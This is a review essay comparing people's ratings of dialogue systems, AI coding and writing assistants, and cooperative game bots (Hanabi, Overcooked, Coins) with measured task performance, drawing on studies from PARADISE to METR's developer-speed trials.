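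Schmitt and Ultes compared callers' ratings with experts' ratings on Let's Go, a telephone service that gives bus times for Pittsburgh. Callers in a laboratory rated each turn with a special device, and experts later rated the same dialogues. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. They also trained a model to predict ratings from information the system logged automatically. Its predictions correlated at 0.86 with the experts' ratings but only 0.67 with the callers'. The correlation with callers' ratings rose to 0.74 when the model also had information about the callers, such as age and gender.

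Expert ratings are probably easier to predict because experts judge only what the recording contains, while callers also react to what they had hoped for. Deriu and colleagues conclude that Interaction Quality is a good substitute for user satisfaction. A correlation of 0.66 is enough to detect a call that is going badly, for example to pass it to a human, but it is weaker support for using expert ratings to measure how satisfied the callers were.

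Later assistants handled many kinds of request, which made rating harder for experts because they had to work out what the user was trying to do. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) therefore uses a simpler scheme in which annotators rate each reply without tracking how the dialogue has gone so far. The users themselves rate the whole dialogue.

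### Conversation without a task

The organisers of the Alexa Prize, a competition for systems that chat about topics such as films or pets, used ratings and conversation length because these chats have no table of correct values from which to compute kappa. When someone asked an Alexa device to chat, it connected them to one of the competing systems at random. At the end, Alexa asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how interested they were in talking to that system again. About one user in five answered. The teams aimed for an average rating of 4 and conversations of 20 minutes.

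*Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (Walker, Harmon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 32,235 rated conversations with Athena, a finalist from the University of California, Santa Cruz. In one semi-final, Athena's average rating of 3.62 was close to the rating goal, but its average conversation lasted 2.12 minutes, about a tenth of the length goal.

The researchers expected users to give better ratings to longer conversations, but the correlation was only 0.134. Noise in the ratings explains only a little of this. Even if the ratings had a reliability of just 0.3 and the logs recorded length perfectly, the true correlation would be only 0.134 / √0.3, or about 0.24. Two sample conversations with students both lasted 41 exchanges, but one student chatted happily about comic books and gave a 5, while the other responded to facts about a film with "I don't care" and gave a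 1.

Ratings were also hard to predict from the conversations. The best of six models explained 13.5% of the variance in ratings, far less than PARADISE models had explained for most task systems. This may be partly because much of a rating depends on the user rather than the conversation. Conversations that ended within four exchanges contained little more than a greeting and a question about the user's name. Most users gave these conversations a 1, but some gave high ratings, and the ratings varied more than those of longer conversations.

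The models predicted conversation length much better. A model that used only features available for any system explained 86% of the variance in length. Walker, Harmon and colleagues suggest that length may therefore be the more reliable measure for training such systems, since users are volunteers who can leave whenever they like. But being easy to predict doesn't make length a good measure of enjoyment, because the student who didn't care about the film also stayed for 41 exchanges.

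The high figure may also have a technical cause. The researchers described each conversation by percentages instead of counts to avoid revealing its length, but percentages can still reveal it. If 1 in 40 of a user's utterances is a compliment, the user must have made at least 40 utterances. A model that can pick out particular values could learn this, while a linear model mostly could not, and the linear model explained only 18%. The researchers removed some features to check for such leaks, and the predictions stayed good, but the remaining percentages could leak length in the same way.

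Changing how evaluators ask for ratings has not solved the problem, since none of the methods Smith and colleagues compared was best in every case. Another approach is to ask narrower questions. Deriu and colleagues describe a score based on whether people judge each reply to be sensible and specific to the conversation. "I don't know" makes sense almost anywhere but is rarely specific. Asking about specificity therefore catches a common failure, in which a system sounds competent but says nothing. But a reply can be sensible, specific and dull, so the score doesn't measure whether anyone enjoyed the conversation.

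### What satisfaction includes besides usefulness

Ratings of task systems also depend on more than the task. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke studied 40 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another for *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*. Five of their 32 crowd workers rated each dialogue overall from 1 to 5 and judged it on six qualities. Two concern usefulness (whether the suggestions were relevant and whether the film seeker accepted one). The other four, which the researchers count as user experience, are understanding, efficiency, interesting chat, and "interest arousal", which means trying to make the seeker curious about an unfamiliar film.

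| Qualities in the model | Variance in overall rating explained |
|---|---|
| Usefulness only | 76% |
| User experience only | 80% |
| Both | 84% |

Usefulness and experience overlap so much here that adding one to the other improves the model by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Part of the overlap comes from the definitions of understanding and efficiency, which both partly measure usefulness. The workers had to judge understanding by whether the recommender understood and fulfilled the request, and efficiency by whether it made a suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges. The same people also gave all the ratings for a dialogue, so a halo effect could have added to the overlap.

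In Siro and colleagues' study, outside raters judged the dialogue satisfactory overall in 96% of cases when a suggestion was relevant and 43% when it was not. They rated 64% of the inefficient dialogues as satisfactory, and their comments suggest that a slow start mattered little if the seeker eventually got a good suggestion. They disliked repetition, and most also disliked it when the recommender gave its own opinion of a film. Chat seemed to help when the seeker was already happy with a suggestion, and to annoy when they were not. The raters had to infer the seeker's satisfaction from what the seeker wrote, so each factor could matter more or less to the seekers themselves.

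Most studies provide much less evidence about what their ratings mean. Braggaar and colleagues reviewed 122 evaluation studies from 2021 or earlier, and found that 81 of them used surveys or ratings, to measure 91 different qualities in total. Some researchers used the System Usability Scale, a standard list of ten statements such as "I thought the system was easy to use", to measure satisfaction, while others used it to measure efficiency. Few studies defined the quality they were interested in, and hardly any gave evidence that their questions measured it. Satisfaction scores from different studies may therefore measure very different things.

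### Satisfaction with language-model assistants

Some recent work estimates users' satisfaction from their conversations instead of asking them. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) studies real programming conversations and uses a language model to score the user's satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. Human reviewers, who looked for signs such as thanks or complaints about an error in the previous reply, agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. This works when users notice a problem and mention it, but there is no complaint to find when they miss the problem or give up and leave.

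*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models predict a user's rating of each reply. One of its comparison models is given only the conversation and a scoring guide, with no information about the user. The guide reserves a 5 for replies that are specific, complete and ready to use, and a 1 for those that clearly fail the user's needs or mislead them. These criteria mostly measure usefulness, so a model that follows the guide closely will not detect that a user found a complete answer tiresome.

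Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, did ask users, and applied PARADISE to their answers. They had programmers use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on a language model, to check whether the code of a medical records system met requirements from HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health data. For each requirement, Copilot judged whether the code met it, explained why, and pointed to the relevant lines. Two experts had worked out the correct answers beforehand.

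The participants rated their agreement with the assistant on a scale where 3 meant "agree" and 4 "strongly agree".

| Part of the answer | Match with the experts (1 is perfect) | Participants' average agreement (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the code meets the requirement | 0.38 | 3.27 |
| Explanation | 0.52 | 3.31 |
| Location in the code | 0.20 | 3.34 |

The figure for explanations measures how similar they were to the experts' text in wording and meaning, not the share that were correct. The other two figures combine how many of the assistant's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found. Participants agreed most with the assistant about the location, where it did worst. In one case, a requirement covered procedures for creating passwords, and the participant strongly agreed when the assistant cited a file that resets them.

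The researchers then fitted a PARADISE model to a separate satisfaction survey. Three of the 21 candidate predictors remained in the model, and task success dropped out. Satisfaction was lower when the assistant's replies were longer (a weight of −0.58) and when more turns consisted of supplying information (−0.49), and higher when the assistant took the initiative (+0.42). The measure of turns supplying information is practically a measure of dialogue length, since it had a 0.98 correlation with the number of turns.

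Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that being right did not predict satisfaction, but their regression can't establish this. It used just over thirty dialogues to test 21 predictors, and task success was the last predictor removed. With so few dialogues, the regression could easily have missed a real but moderate effect, and the three remaining weights could change considerably in a new sample. The comparison with the experts' answers doesn't depend on the regression and is stronger evidence that these programmers often accepted wrong answers. The researchers warn developers not to optimise an assistant for the fitted equation, because that would make inaccurate answers more convincing but no more accurate.

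## Feeling helped compared with measured performance

A person's feeling that an AI system helped them is only a rough guide to whether it did. The same is true of ordinary software. Nielsen and Levy (1994) and Hornbæk and Law (2007) each combined the results of many usability studies and found that users' satisfaction correlated only modestly with their performance.

A modest correlation between how helped users feel and how well they perform can come from users' misjudgment, from noise, or from a performance measure that misses something users rightly care about. To show misjudgment, a study has to ask people about the same quantity it measures. For example, a programmer who says an assistant saved an hour is wrong if the work was timed and took an hour longer. But a writer who calls an assistant unhelpful after it improved her report may have been counting the extra half-hour it took.

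### Quality, effort and ratings in the same sessions

Imai and colleagues compared users' ratings with both the quality of the finished work and the effort that went into it. For three of their four tasks, they used existing sessions in which people worked with an AI agent, running on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, to plan a trip, analyse a table of data, or write the related-work section of a research paper. Of these sessions, 184 produced a finished result. For the fourth task, they collected 42 new sessions in which university students used GPT-5.1 to form a hypothesis about a large set of chatbot conversations, test it in Python and submit a chart.

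An AI judge scored each result from 1 to 5 with a scoring guide for the task. The researchers measured effort in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process:

cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × agent's tokens

The agent's tokens count half because reading is faster than writing. An index then combines quality and cost:

P = z(quality) − z(cost)

Like N in PARADISE, z is the number of standard deviations from the average, which here is the average for the same task. Suppose a travel plan is one standard deviation better than average. P is 1.5 if the session's token use was half a standard deviation below average, and −1 if it was two standard deviations above. Among travel sessions with top-rated plans, token use ranged from 854 to 60,324.

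PARADISE derives its weights from users' satisfaction, whereas this index's equal weights for quality and effort are a design choice. The main findings held under other weights, but the relationship between effort and quality varied by task. Sessions that took more effort tended to produce better related-work sections (a correlation of +0.55) and somewhat better travel plans (+0.27), but worse charts (−0.48). For data tables there was little relationship (−0.13). A low P in a related-work session may therefore come from the same exchanges that made the text good.

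The researchers then checked how users' ratings were related to quality and effort. The last column below compares sessions of similar quality, so a negative number means users gave lower ratings when the same quality took more effort.

| What users rated | Sessions | Correlation with judged quality | Correlation with cost at similar quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 184 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
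| Quality of the result | 155 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Communication with the agent | 41 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Speed (chart task) | 42 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Effectiveness (chart task) | 42 | −0.05 | +0.13 |
| Confidence in the result (chart task) | 42 | 0.00 | +0.41 |

In the last column, only the figures for satisfaction and confidence are statistically distinguishable from zero. Satisfaction fell as effort rose, which is reasonable, since users know first-hand how much work a session took. But the correlation of −0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance, so satisfaction is a poor measure of effort.

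Satisfaction was almost unrelated to judged quality, with a correlation of 0.03 across 184 sessions. Given sampling error, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.17. If the satisfaction ratings and the quality scores each had a reliability of only 0.5, the upper end would rise to about 0.35. Sampling error and noise could therefore hide a moderate link, but probably not a strong one.

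Using an AI judge is a more serious limitation. Two of the researchers scored a sample of the results, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.68 for the agent tasks and 0.74 for the charts, compared with 0.81 between the two humans. The judge was therefore a fair substitute for the researchers, but neither was the traveller the plan was for. To get a 5, a travel plan must list specific flights with their numbers and name the hotels and a restaurant for every meal. Someone who prefers to choose a restaurant on the spot could be delighted with a plan that gets a 3. Users' own ratings of the result correlated at only 0.14 with the judge's scores, so users and judge disagreed about the work itself as well as about how pleasant it had been to produce.

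It is harder to excuse confidence that doesn't match quality, because being confident in a chart means believing it is good. Yet the students' confidence had no correlation with judged quality and rose with effort. Imai and colleagues suggest that people may treat effort as an investment. Careful checking could also have given some students good reason to be confident, but then we would expect their charts to be better, and longer sessions tended to produce worse ones. The students seem to have misjudged their work, though the sample is small. The true correlation between confidence and effort could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6, and the correlation between confidence and quality could be as high as 0.3.

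Imai and colleagues also compared what the agent did in sessions with high and low P. In the top quarter, the agent asked a question to clarify or redirect the work in 44% of its turns, compared with 27% in the bottom quarter. But the number of these questions per session was the same in both groups (1.81). The percentages differ because the top sessions were shorter, and the index selects for short sessions. The researchers recommend that agents ask such questions early. That may be good advice, but an experiment that varies when the agent asks them would be better evidence.

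### Developers' estimates of their own speed

The best evidence of a real error comes from a 2025 trial of AI coding tools. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, restated the trial's results when it reported on a second experiment. In the first trial, which ran from February to June, 16 experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists for open-source projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

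Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed that it had cut the time by about 20%.

Noise can't easily explain this gap, because random errors would mostly have cancelled out in the average. The slowdown itself is less certain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if the true slowdown was 2%, the developers' average belief was off by more than 20 percentage points. The developers also estimated time spent on tasks, which is what METR measured, so a difference in what they valued can't account for the gap.

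The trial tested early-2025 tools with developers who knew their code well, so it is weak evidence about whether AI slows programmers down now. In a note on AI's effect on research, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of the developers' misjudgment to inexperience with AI.

METR began the second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and 4% for the new ones (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero effect.

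METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

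Developers' expectations therefore affected which tasks METR could measure, and those expectations may have been partly right. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. People can be wrong about how much AI helps on average and still know which tasks it is good at. These estimates are only weak evidence of that, given how uncertain the overall effect was.

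An experiment can avoid participants' reluctance to work without AI by giving AI to everyone. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a language model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The speed-up compared with working without AI could be much larger, since this comparison is only between two models.

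This evidence does not show whether people still misjudge their speed as badly as in early 2025. METR's measurements since then suggest that developers who now say AI speeds them up are probably right, but the size of the speedup is less certain. In May 2026, METR knew of only one study, the first trial, that had compared people's estimates with experimental results for the same group and the same quantity.

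Surveys give much higher figures. METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about their work between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR gives several reasons for caution:

- Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.
- Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been better calibrated, or they may have overcorrected.
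- Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

The median respondent also estimated in retrospect that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The respondents may have been right, since they were different people with different jobs and were asked about value rather than time. But the developers in the trial were just as sure that AI was helping.

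Such surveys can influence safety decisions. Anthropic used a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report as part of its case about how far its models could automate AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

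Estimates based on logs can be inaccurate too. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of coding sessions, using a language model to judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The result probably overstates AI's overall benefit, because the records leave out work people did without AI, and because people usually work on things they specialise in, so they would have been faster without AI than a typical engineer. The test also covered only seven METR staff in one month.

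### Speed, output and value

Some of the gap between feeling and measurement comes from performance measures that are too narrow. METR surveyed people about value as well as speed, including how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI. The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, well below the 3 times for speed. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand. The dashboard isn't very important to the project, so the researcher might never have built it without AI. The researcher can be right to feel much faster even if the work is only slightly more valuable.

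Kwa works through a similar problem with a measure that involves no opinions at all, the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa uses a standard economic model in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else they do, such as planning experiments and writing. If code takes up a share β of their time, the amount of code rises by a factor M, and the rest stays the same, the value of their output rises by

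U = M^β

If developers produce eight times as much code and coding takes up half their working time, U is √8, or about 2.8, assuming a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold increase falls to about 4.4 times, and U drops to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which he presents as his opinion, not METR's.

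The developers in the trial may have felt faster because they produced more code for each task, although nobody has tested this explanation. An evaluator who judged speed by lines of code would also have mistaken the extra code for faster work.

Two figures from Anthropic can look contradictory because they describe different quantities. In March 2026, the company's staff reported a median fourfold gain in their output. A month later, the company stated that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its AI progress. Progress depends on computing power as well as labour. Kwa cites a rough formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed-up of progress is the speed-up of labour to the power of 0.55 multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power held constant, a fourfold gain in labour would make progress only about 2.1 times as fast.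 The staff may have overestimated their gains, but most of the gap could arise because one figure describes staff output and the other describes overall progress.

One person's gain may also not fully carry over to the firm. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the amount of software the firms produced didn't rise as much. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code, asked for revisions more often and wrote more comments. A programmer at such a firm could accurately report that AI had made coding faster, while a manager who looked only at finished software would see much less improvement. To evaluate the tool for the firm, the manager would need to count the reviewers' time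 as well as the programmer's.

### Better results that feel worse

Ratings can also be too low. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two professional briefs with an AI assistant running on GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid work at a client's company. For the first brief they wrote, about half the participants had to plan before the assistant would write a draft. One panel asked them who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how detailed it should be, and another then offered choices about the analysis, the structure and the points to consider. The other participants had an ordinary chat window next to their document. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second brief.

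The planning panels improved the briefs but made the assistant less popular.

| First brief | With planning panels | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental workload (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Judged quality (1 to 4) | 0.09 higher | |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1 to 5) | 0.34 lower | |
| Feeling of control (1 to 5) | 0.25 lower | |

The difference in quality is small, about 0.3 standard deviations, and was measured by an AI judge whose scores agreed only moderately with human ones. Human raters scored 107 of the briefs and also found an advantage, a larger one of 0.44 points. Better formatting may explain part of that larger figure, since the human raters saw the briefs with their headings and lists. The researchers had removed these for the AI judge because layout was affecting its scores.

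The benefit also lasted beyond the rated task. On the second brief, people who had used the panels still wrote slightly better texts (0.07 points) and gave the assistant clearer instructions, although both groups spent about the same time and reported a similar workload. About three days later, 65% of the panel users could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the other group. Only about half of the participants answered this follow-up, so the size of the difference in recall is very uncertain.

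The participants may have had good reason to call the version with panels less helpful. Each person used only one version for the first brief, and nobody saw a quality score, so they could not know what the panels had added. They did know that planning was tiring, and some wrote that they had too little time to specify everything at the start or that they wanted more help with revising. For someone with a deadline, saving 11 minutes may well matter more than getting a slightly better brief. Their ratings can be a fair account of the session and still mislead a company that uses them to choose between the two versions. The company would drop the panels and lose the improvement in quality, probably without noticing.

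Research on teaching shows misjudgment more clearly, because students reported on the same thing that researchers tested. Kewenig and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more in classes that made them work actively, but felt that they had learned less. They also cite research in which fluent lecturers made students feel they had learned more without improving their results.

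A plausible explanation is that people take ease as a sign that things are going well. This would fit the developers too, one of whom compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But it doesn't fit the students who made charts, whose confidence rose with effort. People may take effort as a sign of failure when rating a tool and as a sign of quality when rating their own work.

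Performance during a session can be as misleading as feeling helped. According to Kewenig and colleagues, recent large field studies of students mostly found that AI improved results on homework and other tasks where students could use it, but lowered them in closed-book exams. An evaluator who graded only the homework would conclude that the assistant had helped, and the students would probably agree. The evaluator would have to test the students again without the assistant to find the harm.

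## Feeling like a team compared with team results

People who work with an AI partner judge the partner as well as the outcome. They may find it considerate, erratic or maddening, and the team's results may not reflect any of this. Games make it easier to compare these judgments with the team's results, because the rules define success and nobody has to grade the outcome.

### Questions about teamwork

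Robotics researchers call a team fluent when its members fit their actions together well. *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) defines fluency as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities" and describes objective and subjective measures of it. The objective measures are based on timing, such as how long the person stands idle, and the subjective ones on how far people agree with statements about the robot and the team. The two can differ. For example, a robot arm might hand over parts at the right rate while the person next to it never knows when the next one is coming.

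Siu, Peña and colleagues took most of their survey questions from Hoffman's work for a 2021 experiment, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. Participants rated statements such as these from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Quality | Statement |
|---|---|
| Fluency | "The agent and I have good teamwork." |
| Trust | "I do not trust the agent." |
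| Predictability | "The agent is not a reliable teammate." |
| Mutual understanding | "I understand the agent's intentions." |
| Mutual understanding | "The agent does not understand my intentions." |

People's answers may not distinguish between these qualities. According to the HRI Scale Database's entry *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), Hoffman reported the questionnaire's reliability and a test of its validity, but did not test its factor structure (which items measure the same thing). A halo effect is possible here too. An evaluator can therefore use the answers as a general rating of the partnership, but has weaker grounds for concluding that people trusted a partner without understanding it.

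### Why researchers use Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player version, each player sees the other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player either plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a limited supply of tokens on a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Discarding earns a token back. The game ends early if the team plays three wrong cards, and a perfect score is 25.

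Because players can communicate only through hints, they have to work out why their partner gave a particular one. Someone who points out a single red card probably wants the partner to play it. If the partner throws the card away, the hint was wasted and the next one is harder to trust. The restriction also helps researchers, since the game log contains every message and a bot can't win people over with friendly conversation.

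Bots that learn by playing with copies of themselves often develop private codes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) describes Hanabi bots that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. A human partner wouldn't know this code. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), even learning bots from separate training runs scored barely more than zero when paired with each other. A bot's high score with a copy of itself is therefore poor evidence that it will be a good partner for anyone else.

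### Similar scores, different preferences

Siu and colleagues compared SmartBot, which follows rules written by a programmer, with Other-Play, a bot trained to avoid private codes and work well with strangers. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. After a practice game, each of the 29 participants played three games with one bot and three with the other, in varying order. The researchers did not tell them which bot was which.

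The average scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71). This doesn't prove that the bots were equally good partners, because so few people took part and their results varied widely. One person's three-game totals with the two bots differed by 57 points out of a possible 75.

The preferences were much clearer. Participants favoured SmartBot on seven of eight comparison questions, including which bot they trusted more, which understood them better and which was the better player. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference, even though their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

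The piles lie face up on the table, so these players could hardly have overlooked the difference in results, unlike callers who accept a wrong train time. Even so, agreement with "The team is playing well" correlated with the score at only 0.28. Ratings of how well the bot was playing did not correlate significantly with the score.

The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play lower than the 10 novices did on five statements about teamwork, comfort and understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner whose habits are unfamiliar. They add that experience correlated significantly with the score only in games with SmartBot. This is weak support for their explanation, because the correlations of 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play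 are too close to show a real difference.

Participants showed a clear preference between the bots on every question except which one had demanded more mental effort. Their comments suggest that playing with Other-Play was often easy because they had given up on working with it. One complained that when the bot was given information, "he just throws it away". An evaluator who reads low effort as a sign of smooth teamwork would mistake giving up for cooperation.

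### More players and more bots

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment by the same group, with 241 people. The researchers looked for properties of a bot that predict how people will rate it, including some that can be measured without human players. Participants played blocks of games with the bots and answered questions about them, and the researchers summed the answers into one teamwork rating. Participants could also press a "questionable move" button during play.

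The button doesn't depend on what people remember at the end of a block. But someone might press it after a real blunder or after a good move they didn't understand, so researchers have to look at the game to tell which it was.

The score that a person and a bot achieved together had a correlation of 0.35 with the teamwork rating, which fell to 0.20 when a bot that moved at random was excluded. The score therefore accounted for about 12% of the variance in ratings with the random bot and 4% without it. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer choosing between serious candidates, because a random bot can be rejected without a survey.

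Noise probably hides part of the link, since a Hanabi score depends on the order of the deck as well as on the players. Suppose the score has a reliability of 0.4 and the rating one of 0.8. Then the true correlation without the random bot would be

0.20 / √(0.4 × 0.8) = 0.35

That would be a real relationship, but the score would account for only about an eighth of the variation in how people felt about their partners.

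Discarding a card that the bot knows is playable, which is almost always a mistake, was closely linked to low teamwork ratings. For each additional percentage point of turns on which a bot did this, its rating was about 9 points lower. That figure is an extrapolation, because no bot except the random one did it on more than 0.5% of turns. Within that range, the predicted difference is at most 4.5 points. Bots that make this mistake may also have other annoying habits, so fixing it might not raise the rating by as much.

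People liked some of the learned bots at least as much as the rule-based ones, so the 2021 participants' dislike of Other-Play is not evidence that people dislike learned partners in general. More likely, people dislike behaviour that they can't interpret or that looks like an obvious blunder, and either kind of bot can behave that way.

### Partners in other games

In Overcooked, two players cook and deliver soup in a small shared kitchen, and both receive the same reward. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds with AI partners trained in different ways. After every two rounds, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred.

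One partner had trained with copies of 32 other agents, saved at the beginning, middle and end of those agents' training. It had to learn to work with both beginners and experts, and with partners who had different habits. Teams with this partner delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to all the others, so both measures ranked it first.

The two measures differed for the partners that did less well. Teams delivered about as many soups with a partner trained with an imitation of human players as with one trained in a group of other agents, yet people clearly preferred the partner trained with the imitation. Preferences and scores may have matched for the best partner because bad coordination in Overcooked is easy to see and directly lowers the score. For example, a partner who blocks a doorway annoys the player and also delays the soup. One participant noticed that some partners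 moved out of the way while others got stuck.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, also gave people the chance to leave a partner. Their game, Coins, is only partly cooperative. In the original version, a player gains one point for each coin they take, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. The researchers trained a selfish and a prosocial agent, and made a clumsy version of each by replacing half of its moves. Across three experiments, 501 people played one-minute rounds with these agents and rated how warm and competent the agents seemed.

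In the third experiment, 301 people played one round with one agent, rated the agent, and chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. A model based on the player's score explained about 10% of the variation in these choices, compared with 24% for a model based on perceived warmth and competence. People were more likely to stay with an agent that seemed warm, while perceived competence had no significant effect.

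In the first two experiments, in which people only stated their preferences, seeming competent counted against an agent. People preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient selfish one. This makes sense in Coins, where an efficient selfish opponent takes more of the player's coins, but there is no reason to expect this in Hanabi, where the players share every point.

The third experiment shows that such ratings can predict people's choices as well as their stated preferences. But it doesn't show that people chose for emotional reasons rather than to earn more, because the rules had changed to make a considerate partner profitable. A player now also earned two points whenever the partner collected a coin of the partner's own colour. Seeing the agent leave their coins alone may have helped players predict the next round better than one minute's score could. The same people also supplied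 both the ratings and the choices, so someone who had already decided to stay might have rated the agent as warmer.

### What people mean by being a team

Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues developed two newer questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026). Participants use one to rate how cooperative their partner was, for example whether it made its goals clear, and the other to rate the team, the partner's contribution and their own contribution separately. In one study, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners and gave ratings from 1 to 6.

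| Average rating | Human partner | Rule-based bot | Learned bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cooperativeness | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Feeling of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The students rated their own contribution almost the same whoever they played with. When the teamwork was poor, they evidently blamed their partner. Attig and colleagues suggest that people may like to see themselves as cooperative, and that Hanabi leaves players little choice about whether to cooperate. The questions about one's own contribution also had low reliability (0.37 to 0.50 in the Hanabi games), so they may have missed some real differences.

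The learned bot may have deserved its low ratings. It had trained only with the rule-based bot, and bots that learn with a single partner usually make more mistakes with other partners. Researchers would have to compare the ratings with the game results to know how well the ratings fit the bots' play, and Attig and colleagues recommend this comparison for future work. The human partner's small lead over the rule-based bot is harder to interpret, because just before giving their ratings, students learned whether they had played with a human or an AI.

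Attig and colleagues also gave the questionnaires to 182 people who used a chatbot running on GPT-4o Mini to correct factual errors in encyclopedia articles. One version of the chatbot only helped with the corrections, another also added sources, and a third simplified the text as well, which conflicted with the task. The fourth failed to help with the facts. Across the four versions, the feeling of being a team correlated with how competent the chatbot seemed (0.55 to 0.77), how warm it seemed (0.57 to 0.68) and how useful people found its output (0.39 to 0.66).

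So feeling like a team with a chatbot seems to involve judging its ability as well as liking it. Part of the overlap may be a halo effect, because people answered all the questions in one session. The correlations only link ratings to other ratings, so they can't show whether people who felt part of a team corrected more errors. The Hanabi results can't settle this for language models either, because a chatbot can explain what it is doing, which might make people feel that they understand it without making its behaviour any easier to predict.

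### Two explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that liking a partner is a poor predictor of results. Players who doubled their score with Other-Play still wanted SmartBot as a partner, and among the bots that didn't move at random, scores were only weakly related to teamwork ratings. For someone who wants the highest score in the next game, past scores are a better basis for choosing a partner.

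Siu and colleagues favour a different explanation, that people's ratings reflect qualities that matter for teamwork but barely affect the score of a short game. People can plan around a predictable partner and may notice sooner when it makes a mistake. A bot that throws away a playable card once in 200 turns loses few points, but its human partner has reason to wonder what it would do when more is at stake. Three games may also be too few for good mutual understanding to raise scores. The 2021 participants scored higher in their second set of games than in their first, so they were still learning.

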